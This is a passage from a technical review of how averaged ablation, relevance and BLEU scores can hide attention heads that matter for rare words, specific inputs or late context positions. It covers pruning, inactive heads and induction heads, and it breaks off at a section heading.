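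To check that the heads mattered, Neo and colleagues zeroed them one at a time in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and compared the fall in the token's probability on prompts labelled head-active and head-inactive. The fall was larger on the active prompts. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave p-values of about 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻²³ for the three models. Such small p-values make chance a poor explanation for the difference, but they don't measure its size. Neo and colleagues describe the change as "relatively small" compared with the original probabilities and show it in a plot, not as an average. They suggest it may be small because similar heads are active in the same contexts or because other heads take over when one is missing.

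The plot omits outliers to make the rest easier to see. This does not matter for a question about average effects, but a prompt on which one head determines the prediction would be among the outliers. The comparison therefore shows that these heads help more in some contexts than in others, but not whether any of them is ever essential. The sample is also very selective, since every prompt in both groups already activated the neuron strongly. On ordinary text, where the next token is usually not "as", the same heads may contribute nothing to predicting that word or may have a different function.

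### Heads with several jobs

That a head may be busy with something else is the main concern of Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*. HeadVis is an interactive tool from Anthropic for browsing what a head attends to and writes across a broad sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's own models. Earlier work had identified one of the model's early heads as helping to measure the width of a line, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader sample the same head had two other behaviours:

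- It connects the two halves of a year. The model's vocabulary splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.
- It connects the pieces of long words, for instance from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The head's internal activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated. Most of the examples they browsed fit one of the three, but the examples did not reveal the exact rule. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the vocabulary splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

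Another head had become known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages on which it was most active contained one. It seems to find, more generally, content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including the labels in a sentiment task and the speakers in a dialogue. This head's activations form one continuous cloud, and the researchers' best guess is that it does one thing. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples closely and have no description precise enough to test.

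A consistent result on designed sentences can also make us think we understand a head better than we do. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them doesn't. In 98% of these, one head attended from the country to the misplaced city more than to any other city. But in ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places.

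Luger and colleagues examined attention patterns, activations and attributions, but did not measure the loss after removing a head. So we know what these heads respond to, but not how much the model's predictions depend on each behaviour. The line-width head might matter greatly for years and hardly at all for long words, or the reverse. Their work does show that a test set can miss most of a head's activity. A set of multiple-choice questions would cover only a small part of what the second head does, and a test of line breaking would cover only a small part of what the first does. Such checks no longer require access to a company's models, because *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version of HeadVis that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

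### Heads that are idle on a given input

If heads serve narrow classes of tokens, many should have nothing to do on any particular text. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, estimated how many by judging every head afresh on every input. They compared 12 scores in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The most reliable one measures how much a head writes relative to its neighbours. Let *z_{h,i}(x)* be the output of head *h* at position *i* of input *x*, before the output matrix. The score is

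$$r_h(x) = \frac{a_h(x)}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{g=1}^{H} a_g(x)}, \qquad a_h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_{h,i}(x)\rVert$$

where *H* is the number of heads in the layer and *N* the number of positions. A head counts as inactive on that input if its score is below a chosen threshold, and its output is then set to zero for the whole input. On the next input the selection starts again, so the model may lose a different set of heads.

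Using the best score for each model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero an average of 12.2% of heads and keep accuracy on the MMLU exam questions within 1% of the intact model's. The share ranged from 5.8% to 20.6% across models. On two easier question sets, the average was 21.4% for everyday physics and 14.5% for working out what a pronoun refers to. When they selected heads only by whether they attend to the first token, a common sign that a head is inactive, the average on MMLU was just 4.6%.

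Heads are labelled "inactive" relative to the average head in their layer. In one OLMo model, labelling 15% of heads inactive required a threshold of about 0.45, so some of those heads wrote nearly half as much as the average. The score is also an average over positions, and the MMLU prompts are about 3,000 tokens long. A head that wrote nothing at 2,999 positions and ten times the layer's average at the remaining one would score about 0.003 and count as inactive, even if that position held the word needed to answer the question. A 1% tolerance also leaves room for answers to change. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a drop of one percentage point is a net loss of about 140 correct answers, and more answers than that may have changed in both directions.

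### Why an idle head may still be needed

The 12.2% is an average, so it doesn't establish that an eighth of the heads could be removed permanently. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 17.1%, or about 175 of 1,024 heads on a typical question. The average would be the same whether the same 175 heads were idle on every question or every head was idle on 17% of questions. In the first case, all 175 could be removed permanently without harm on this exam, but in the second, none could.

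An experiment by Guo and colleagues (2024), described by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, provides direct evidence that some heads are idle only on some kinds of text. Guo and colleagues zeroed individual heads in Llama-2-7B and found that the change in loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. A head that matters for code could therefore look expendable if it were tested only on encyclopedia articles.

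Xu found something similar for single heads in OLMo 1B, using prompts that name two people and their cities and then ask where one of them lives. The five heads Xu selected for this task look idle because they attend mainly to the first token, as do 78% of the model's heads. The intact model answered 79% of the prompts correctly. Removing one head at a time lowered accuracy by 17, 10 and 6 percentage points for three of the five, barely changed it for the fourth and raised it by 13 points for the fifth.

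Permanently removing heads also becomes riskier as more are removed. Suppose a head is idle on 99% of questions, and removing it spoils one in five answers on the rest. Deleting it spoils 0.2% of all answers, which is within a tolerance of 1%. But deleting a hundred such heads, each active on its own random 1% of questions, would spoil about 18% of answers, even though deleting any one of them is within the tolerance. Zeroing each head only on the questions where it is idle would spoil none, but this requires identifying the idle heads for each question. The best score for doing so requires computing every head's output first, so it saves no computation.

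## Rare-word heads in translation models

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found a head that attends to rare words in each of the four translation models they examined. The average importance score they used to find it placed it far ahead of every other head in its layer. Such a score might be expected to miss a head that helps only with rare words, because the head would act on few tokens, even if it mattered a great deal on each. BLEU, the translation score they used to judge how many heads a model can lose, is also an average, and it is more likely to hide the effect of such a head.

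### Relevance averaged over generation steps

Voita and colleagues trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly translation workshop that publishes data. They trained another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. Like the translation model that Michel and colleagues pruned, each has an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the translation one token at a time. Encoder heads move information between English tokens, decoder heads move it between the tokens already written, and a third kind moves it from the English tokens to the translation. Each kind has eight heads in each of six layers, which makes 48 heads of each kind and 144 in all.

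To rank the encoder heads, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first designed to find the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. It starts from the logit of the token that the model rates highest at one step of the translation. It divides this number among the neurons that produced it, then divides each neuron's portion among that neuron's own inputs, and so on back to the heads. If a neuron *v* is a sum of inputs *u* with weights *W_uv*, the share of *v*'s relevance that passes to *u* is

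$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{uv}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'v}\,u'}$$

For example, if a neuron's value of 6 is the sum of 4, 3 and −1, its inputs receive 67%, 50% and −17% of its relevance. The shares add up to 100%, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The rule does not account for the non-linear functions between layers.

A head's relevance *R_h(t)* at generation step *t* is the sum over its neurons. Voita and colleagues normalised it over the heads *g* of the same layer and averaged the result over all *T* steps in a set of held-out sentences:

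$$\bar R_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_h(t)}{\sum_g R_g(t)}$$

In a blog post on the work, Voita stresses that this measures importance "on average, not for a single prediction".

Relevance propagation removes nothing from the model, so the score doesn't measure how much the loss would rise without the head. It also traces the token the model scores highest, even if that token is wrong. The score is normalised within each layer, so it only compares heads in the same layer, and a few extreme steps can't raise it much. If all relevances are positive, a head with 10% of its layer's relevance at 95% of steps and 90% at the rest averages 14%, compared with 12.5% for each of eight equal heads. A head that scores far above the others in its layer therefore probably has a large share at many steps.

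### The head that attends to rare words

In all four models, one head in the encoder's first layer had much higher relevance than the other seven. Voita and colleagues found that this head tends to attend to the least frequent tokens in a sentence. They measured this on sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most frequent in the vocabulary. In the subtitle data, the head attended to the rarest token 66% of the time and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time. In the models trained on WMT, it attended to one of the two rarest more than 50% of the time.

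The WMT figure is lower, but it is about six times the chance rate, while the subtitle figure is about three times. Subtitle sentences average 8 tokens and WMT sentences 24, so a head that picked tokens at random would pick one of the two rarest about 25% of the time in subtitles and 8% in WMT. The true chance rates are somewhat higher because sentence lengths vary.

It is unclear whether the head responds to rarity itself or to something correlated with it. Nouns and names are usually rarer than articles and prepositions, so a head that favoured nouns would also often attend to the rarest token. Voita and colleagues compared the heads that seemed to track grammar with a simple rule based on word position, but they report no such baseline for the rare-word head. Comparing that head with a rule that always picks a noun would help to distinguish the two explanations.

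### Low average attention, high average relevance

Voita and colleagues also computed each head's "confidence", the average over tokens of its largest attention weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token. Confidence and relevance mostly agreed. Heads that attend to the previous or next token had confidence above 0.8 and tended to rank high on relevance. The one clear exception was the rare-word head, which had the highest relevance in its layer but low confidence.

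Ranking heads by confidence would have missed the rare-word head. Confidence measures how narrowly a head focuses, and a head that divides its attention equally among three rare words can't have a maximum weight above one third, even if the model needs all three. The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that several heads in EuroLLM 1.7B, a small multilingual language model, gave high average attention to context that should settle a choice such as grammatical gender. Changing the strength of that attention made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

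The head's high average relevance makes sense because nearly every sentence has a rarest word, even though each rare word appears in few sentences. The head therefore has a word to attend to almost all the time, whereas a successor head is of little use in a text without lists.

The head's contribution is less clear. It may mainly help the decoder translate the rare word itself. Its effect would then fall on a few output tokens, and its tail share would be high. Or it may pass information about the rare word to the rest of the sentence. "Penicillin", for instance, is a strong clue that "culture" refers to bacteria. In that case the head would help with many ordinary words, and its effect could be spread fairly evenly across tokens. Voita and colleagues' results fit both accounts, because they don't report the effect of ablating this head alone or split any ablation losses by word frequency.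 One could test this by ablating the head, recording the per-token effect on reference translations, and grouping the tokens by the frequency of the English words they translate.

### Pruning with gates

To find out how many heads the model needs, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate *g_h* between 0 and 1 and trained the model to close as many gates as it could afford. Their training objective was

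$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0)\right)$$

where the sum is the expected number of heads that remain and λ is the price of keeping one. Counting open gates gives whole numbers, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution that can take the values 0, 1 and anything between, and trained the parameters of that distribution. They started from a fully trained model, held the decoder fixed and continued to train the encoder along with its gates. By the end, almost every gate was either fully open or fully closed.

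A gate has the same setting for every sentence, so this method also selects heads by their average value. If the translation loss is an average per token, closing a gate lowers the training objective whenever that loss rises by less than λ once the other heads have adapted. If λ were 0.01 nats, training would close head C from the constructed example, whose mean effect is 0.008 nats, and keep a head that lowers the loss by 0.02 nats on every token.

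The models translated almost as well without most of their encoder heads. On WMT, removing 38 of the 48 lowered the English-Russian score by only 0.15 BLEU, and on OpenSubtitles, removing all but 4 lowered it by 0.25. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the WMT model and kept only 58, the score fell from 29.6 to 29.36 BLEU. A model trained from scratch with the same 58 heads reached only 28.95. Heads that a trained model doesn't need may therefore still have been useful during training.

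With 17 of its 48 encoder heads left, the subtitle model still had heads for every function Voita and colleagues had identified, including attention to rare words. In their text, they don't describe what happened to the rare-word head after that point. They report that the heads tracking neighbouring words and grammatical relations were removed last, which suggests but doesn't establish that the rare-word head was removed earlier.

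A record of which gates close would still differ from an ablation result. Michel and colleagues left the rest of the model unchanged when they removed heads, whereas here the encoder kept learning. As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to the remaining heads. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammar too. A head can therefore disappear with little effect on performance because another has taken over its function, even if removing it from the original model would have done serious damage.

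### How much a small fall in BLEU can hide

BLEU is an average by design. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, the 2002 paper that introduced it, note that it needs to agree with human judges only over a whole test set, since scores on single sentences often won't. The score counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output also occur in a human translation. It pools these counts over all sentences, computes the matching fraction *p_n* for each length *n*, and combines the four:

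$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

*BP* is a penalty for output that is too short. Implementations usually multiply the result by 100.

The score treats a wrong rare word much like any other wrong word, and rare words are a small part of the text. Suppose a model originally gets *M* words right and pruning spoils *F* of them, scattered through the text. Each matching sequence of *n* words contains *n* correct words, so these errors destroy about *nF/M* of the matching sequences of that length. Averaging over the four lengths gives

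$$\frac{\Delta \text{BLEU}}{\text{BLEU}} \approx -\frac{1+2+3+4}{4}\cdot\frac{F}{M} = -2.5\,\frac{F}{M}$$

A drop of 0.15 from 29.6 is a relative drop of 0.5%, which corresponds to losing 0.2% of the correct words. If rare words make up 1% of the correct words and all the new errors are on rare words, the model has lost a fifth of its correct rare-word translations. Under the same assumptions, the subtitle model, which dropped 0.25 from 32.4, has lost nearly a third.

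The BLEU results don't rule out these extreme cases, though nothing in the paper suggests that the damage was so concentrated. A rare word among mistranslated neighbours belongs to fewer matching sequences, so mistranslating it lowers the score even less. Better translations of common words could also offset further losses in the score.

One remedy is to count every distinct word equally, however often it occurs. Gowda, Lignos and colleagues (2021), in *Macro-Average*, compute an F1 score for each distinct word in the vocabulary, which combines how often the system's uses of the word are right with how many of the expected uses it produces. They then take the plain average:

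$$\text{MacroF}_1 = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c \in V} F_1(c)$$

The macro-average gives a word that occurs once in the test set the same weight as "the". For French to English, Gowda and colleagues compared a system trained on translated sentence pairs with one trained without any. Their BLEU scores were almost equal, at 31.1 and 31.2, but their macro-averages were 41.6 and 33.6. Two systems with nearly equal BLEU can therefore differ greatly in how well they handle the vocabulary. The macro-average is a poor guide to fluency because it ignores word order, so in a pruning experiment it would supplement BLEU rather than replace it. If the macro-average fell while BLEU stayed nearly constant, that would be a sign that the pruned model had lost rare words.

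### What compression does to rare items

Experiments that remove individual weights from a network give more direct evidence of uneven damage. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained populations of 30 image classifiers with and without magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, deleting half the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy in 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637.

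The evidence is weaker at lighter compression than the counts suggest. Deleting 30% of the weights produced significant changes in 68 classes, but with 1,000 classes and a threshold of p = 0.05, chance alone would produce about 50. Hooker and colleagues also counted images for which the most common answer differed between the intact and pruned populations, and found 1,819 at 30% pruning. Storing the weights at half precision changed the most common answer for 2,019 images while lowering accuracy by only 0.03 points, so many of these images were probably borderline cases.

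The affected images also included some with doubtful labels, not only rare but valuable cases. At 90% pruning, the most common answer had changed for about a tenth of the test images. In a study with 85 people, participants judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images they saw, compared with 9% of the others.

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, applied magnitude pruning to models translating from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. They removed weights gradually during training, so the models had time to adapt. They could remove between 50% and 80% of the weights and still keep BLEU at 95% or more of its original value. When they removed 90% or more, scores fell faster on randomly chosen sentences than on a test set of frequent ones. For German, they also grouped sentences by the average log-frequency of their tokens, which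 is close to the split that the head experiments lack. The table gives BLEU for the intact model and for one with 90% of its weights removed.

| Average token frequency | Training sentences | Test set of frequent sentences | Random test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.04 → 24.93 | 31.41 → 29.45 | 22.35 → 23.08 |
| Middle | 80.09 → 26.82 | 35.37 → 34.68 | 23.99 → 23.58 |
| High | 78.91 → 28.58 | 48.56 → 48.05 | 25.47 → 24.86 |

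Pruning harmed sentences with rare words most in only one of the three comparisons. In the test set of frequent sentences, the low-frequency group lost about 2 points and the high-frequency group lost half a point. In the random test set, the low-frequency group improved slightly. On training sentences, the low-frequency group fell 37 points, less than the other two groups, which fell 53 and 50, though Ahia and colleagues call the low-frequency fall striking. The unpruned model had memorised much of its training text, both common and rare, and this didn't help it with new sentences.

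The damage was clearer when researchers compressed a finished model without further training. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) did this with M2M-100, a 12-billion-parameter model that translates between 100 languages. Deleting 30% of the weights lowered the average score on a version of BLEU by 6.6% across about 3,700 language pairs. Scores fell most for the languages with the least training data.

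Mohammadshahi and colleagues scored each sentence from 0 to 1 based on shared character sequences. The score fell by more than 0.5 on 1,521 sentences, where the compressed model often wrote in the wrong language or produced text unrelated to the source. The test set has about a thousand sentences per language pair, so this is roughly one sentence in 2,500. Complete failure on that fraction would lower an average on a 100-point scale by at most 0.04 points. The score rose by more than 0.5 on another 863 sentences, often because the original model had produced unrelated text and the compressed one didn't.

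They also tested words with several meanings, where a weakened model might choose the most common one too often. The measured tendency to choose too common a meaning was 52.8 for the original model, 52.9 after 30% pruning and 53.4 after 45%. It changed little or not at all, even though the 45% pruned model had lost a third of its average translation score.

These experiments delete weights throughout the network, so they don't isolate the effect of attention heads. In both translation studies, the deleted weights include some from the embeddings, the vectors that represent the vocabulary, so a rare word's representation may be damaged before it reaches any head.

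### Head ablations in language models that translate

Recent studies have also ablated heads in general-purpose language models that can translate. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), removing the heads most responsible for translation lowered BLEU in all eight target languages of two models, by about twice as much as removing random heads. Removing them also hurt performance on single-language tasks, so these heads don't serve translation alone. *Translation Heads* (2026) separates heads that maintain the output language from heads that transfer the meaning. Removing 1% of Gemma-3-12B's heads, all from the first group, made the model produce French mixed with English and other languages. Both studies measure the damage with test-set averages, which can't show whether it falls mainly on rare words.

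Researchers now look for different kinds of head, too. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the crucial heads into those that attend to the words to be translated, those that attend to cues such as the name of a language, and those that spread their attention across the input. Word frequency doesn't define any of these groups. A head that favours rare words could belong to the first group, but finding it would require a separate measurement.

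Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, separated rare from common tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models predicting ordinary text. Liu found 15 to 20 neurons in the last layer with unusually large effects on the loss for rare tokens, then ablated attention heads to see which heads activated these neurons. In Pythia-410M, removing the most influential head lowered the neurons' activation by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42% for a whole layer of heads. Liu concludes that no particular head directs rare tokens to these neurons.

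This is weak evidence against rare-word heads in general. Liu measured the effect of heads on neuron activations, not on the loss, and a head could help with rare tokens without changing those activations. The ablation is also doubtful, because the formula in the paper's appendix sets a head's attention scores to zero before the softmax. The head then attends equally to every available position and still produces an output. The paper also defines "rare" in two ways, as the less frequent half of the sampled tokens in the main text and as tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences in the appendix. A head that matters only for very rare words could go unnoticed if half of all sampled tokens count as rare.

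## Induction heads, repeated text and late positions

An induction head makes repeated sequences more likely, unlike L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which makes repeated words less likely. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, the induction head raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, once a story has introduced "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This is useful where text repeats itself, and later tokens have more earlier text to repeat. The head's effect therefore varies from token to token and grows over the context.

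### How an induction head continues a repetition

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose token B follows token A early in a text, and A then occurs again.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of B then holds a record that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head attends to earlier positions whose record of the preceding token matches the current token. This leads it to the position of B.
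3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The rule works for any tokens A and B, even in random sequences, so researchers use such sequences to find the heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, who studied 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. They measured how much of its attention each head gave to the tokens that the rule would pick. They counted a head as an induction head if this share was high and its output raised the logits of the tokens it attended to.

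One-layer models never developed induction heads. Olsson and colleagues then modified the attention mechanism so that a head could match on the preceding token without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also became much better at using their context. This is good evidence that the matching step had been the obstacle.

Exact matching explains only part of what induction heads do. In a replication published alongside the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of the previous-token head and the induction head in two-layer models with idealised versions. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head causes. For the induction head, exact matches on one token recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens recovered another 10%. In a model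 with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that match more loosely, including one that attends to the corresponding word when a text repeats a sentence in another language.

### Which tokens continue a repetition

Repetition is common in ordinary text. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that 22.7% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, complete a pair that has already occurred in the same context. The share is 40.8% in a version of the Pile. Both figures use Llama-2's vocabulary and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training a model without any loss on tokens that induction could predict, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens.

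A model can predict many of these tokens without an induction head. For example, "of the" recurs in almost every document, and general statistics are enough to predict "the" after "of". Pairs that recur within a context but are rare in the corpus (at most 1,250 occurrences per 10 billion tokens) account for only 1.7% of tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 3.8% in the Pile. An induction head should help most with these pairs, because only the context makes the second token likely.

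*Zoology* (2023) offers indirect support by comparing models that use attention with models that use gated convolutions, which handle such look-ups poorly. By its count, 6.4% of tokens in the Pile complete a rare repeated pair, and these tokens account for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between the two designs. If the 82% is a share of the loss difference summed over all tokens, the gap on these tokens is about 13 times the average. However, the paper compares whole architectures, and attention does more than induction, so the 82% is not the tail share of any head.

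Repeats also become more likely as a text goes on. Take pairs that occur about once every 500 tokens in some document. If they are scattered at random, the chance that such a pair has already occurred by position *j* is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{j}$$

If a pair of tokens occurs at random about once every 500 tokens, the chance that it has already appeared is about 10% at position 50, 63% at position 500 and nearly 100% at position 4,000. If an induction head gives a fixed benefit whenever such a pair recurs, its average effect on these pairs is 14 times as large in texts of 4,096 tokens as in texts of 64. Real repeats often come sooner, because names and topic words cluster, but the head's mean importance score still depends on the length of the texts in the dataset as well as on their subject.

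### A vector of losses in place of an average

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in their small models. In the same period, the models became much better at using context and the average loss showed a visible bump, so averaging does not hide the importance of induction heads as a group. The researchers point out that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would be microscopic on a curve that averages over so many tokens.

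On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the changes in loss from before to after this phase were on repeated tokens, which the curve doesn't show. The model got better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head can thus raise the loss where a repetition breaks off, and these increases cancel part of its gains in a signed average.

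For a systematic comparison, they took 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and kept the loss on one randomly chosen token from each, using the same tokens for every model and every stage of training. Each model is then represented by a vector ℓ of 10,000 losses. Taking only one token per passage also prevents a few very repetitive documents from dominating the result. They computed the change in this vector across the phase in which induction heads form, scaled it to length one, and projected each head's ablation effects onto it:

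$$v = \frac{\ell^{\text{after}} - \ell^{\text{before}}}{\lVert \ell^{\text{after}} - \ell^{\text{before}} \rVert}, \qquad a_h = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} v_i\, d_h(i)$$

Here *d_h(i)* is the per-token effect of head *h* on the *i*-th token. A negative *a_h* means removing the head partly undoes what the model learned in that phase. Induction heads had negative scores.

The mean importance score is also a weighted sum of per-token effects, with the same weight of 1/10,000 on every token. The projection gives the largest weights to the tokens whose loss changed most in training. Suppose the phase lowered the loss by 2 nats on 400 of the 10,000 tokens and did not change it on the rest. Removing one head raises the loss by 1 nat on each of those 400 tokens, and removing another raises it by 0.04 nats on every token. Both heads have a mean effect of 0.04 nats, but their projections are −20 and −0.8.

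This works only because the researchers already had a direction to test. A head that matters a lot on tokens that didn't change in that phase would have a projection near zero. A strongly negative projection also doesn't prove that a head does induction. In the six-layer model without neurons, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating a head that isn't an induction head by their definition had an effect similar to reversing the phase, and they could not explain why.

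### Token 500 minus token 50

Olsson and colleagues also measured what each head contributes to the use of context. They defined a model's in-context learning score as the average loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss at the 50th:

$$S = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before induction heads formed and about 0.4 nats afterwards. If δₕ(*j*) is the average per-token effect of head *h* at position *j*, then removing the head changes the score by

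$$\Delta S_h = \delta_h(500) - \delta_h(50)$$

A positive value means that the head helps more at token 500 than at token 50.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses pattern-preserving ablation for its main-text results. This method takes two runs. The first saves the attention weights of all heads, and the second sets one head's output to zero while forcing every head to use the saved weights. Removing a head then changes what later heads copy but not where they attend. This isolates one route of influence but has a serious drawback for previous-token heads, which contribute to induction by determining where a later head attends. The ablation leaves that contribution in place, so a previous-token head can look unimportant even if induction would fail without it.

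The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations on two series of small models with one to six layers, one series with neuron layers and one without, at many stages of training. In the models without neurons, almost all of the in-context learning, by this measure, came from induction heads. Removing any one of most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the context, so when a model gets worse at using general knowledge, the context has more to contribute.

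In models with neuron layers, there was still strong evidence that induction heads contribute to the effect, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it. Neurons can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effects of removing single heads no longer simply add up. In the six-layer model of this series, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction.

The researchers ran no ablations on their full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, and the compute needed for each run grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Testing every head of the largest model would therefore have taken about 10,000 times as much compute as testing every head of the smallest. For large models, the researchers' evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning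 is mainly correlational.

The score was also nearly the same, about 0.4 nats, for a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes most of it. Likewise, a head that lowers the loss by 1 nat at both positions contributes nothing to the score.

### Few-shot accuracy gives a different ranking

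"In-context learning" also means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether the same heads matter for both kinds of in-context learning. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the examples, in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

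To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer *y* rose:

$$F_h = p\left(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; z_h \to \bar z_h^{\,\text{task}}\right) - p\left(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\right)$$

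where *z_h* is the head's output. For the ablations, they ranked heads by the average of this score over 26 tasks. A head that adds 0.5 to the probability of the correct answer in one task and nothing in the others averages only 0.019, so the ranking favours heads that serve many tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads in each ranking. Few of the top heads were on both lists, but function-vector heads had fairly high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. To separate the two types, they repeated the ablations of each type while leaving the top 2% of heads of the other type intact. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They also measured the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500 on 10,000 passages from the Pile.

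Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened with model size. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. But in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, and this gap narrowed as models grew.

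The tests score different tokens, which probably explains much of the reversal. A few-shot test scores only the answer to the final question. In tasks such as translating a new word into German, that answer usually isn't in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy. If the prompt marks every answer with the same label, such as "A:", literal induction would favour the answer to an earlier question. By contrast, ordinary text contains many names and phrases that continue the same way when they recur.

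### Curves of the effect by position

The difference between two positions can also give a misleading picture of the heads' importance in ordinary text. In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published curves that show the effect along the whole context. They compared three models, each trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

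- a standard model with 36 layers and about 3 billion parameters;
- a "grown" model, which started with 4 layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating the middle four during training;
- a "looped" model, which has 28 distinct layers and applies eight of them twice on each run.

They selected heads much as Yin and Steinhardt did, removing 9% of each model's 576 heads at a time for the main plot. They then mean-ablated these 51 heads together and measured the loss on 10,000 FineWeb-Edu documents at each of 4,096 positions, about 41 million predictions per run. The plotted quantity is

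$$\delta_j = \bar\ell_j^{\,\text{ablated}} - \bar\ell_j^{\,\text{intact}}$$

where the bar denotes an average over the documents at position *j*. They grouped neighbouring positions and smoothed the result.

After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function-vector heads then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. The induction-head damage eventually became the larger of the two in the grown and looped models, but not in the standard model.

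Kapl and colleagues also computed an in-context learning score for each model, defined as the average loss at positions 40 to 60 minus the average loss at positions 490 to 510. Removing induction heads damaged this score more than removing function-vector heads did in all three models. Yet in the standard model, function-vector heads mattered more for predicting late tokens. Their effect is large at both early and late positions, so most of it cancels in the subtraction. The losses at late positions are a more direct measure of which heads the model needs there.

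The score can get worse while the model improves. It declined during training for all three models because their predictions improved more for early tokens than for later ones.

Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between the models' curves could be due to chance. The curves include no comparison with removing randomly chosen heads, and removing any 51 heads would probably raise the loss somewhat. At least 39 of the 51 heads removed for induction are not among the 12 strongest induction heads, so the curve doesn't measure the effect of those 12 alone.

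Removing heads in groups has an advantage in the grown model, where ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descend from two heads in the original four-layer model. If these descendants still do similar work, each could look dispensable when removed alone.

### What an average within one position hides

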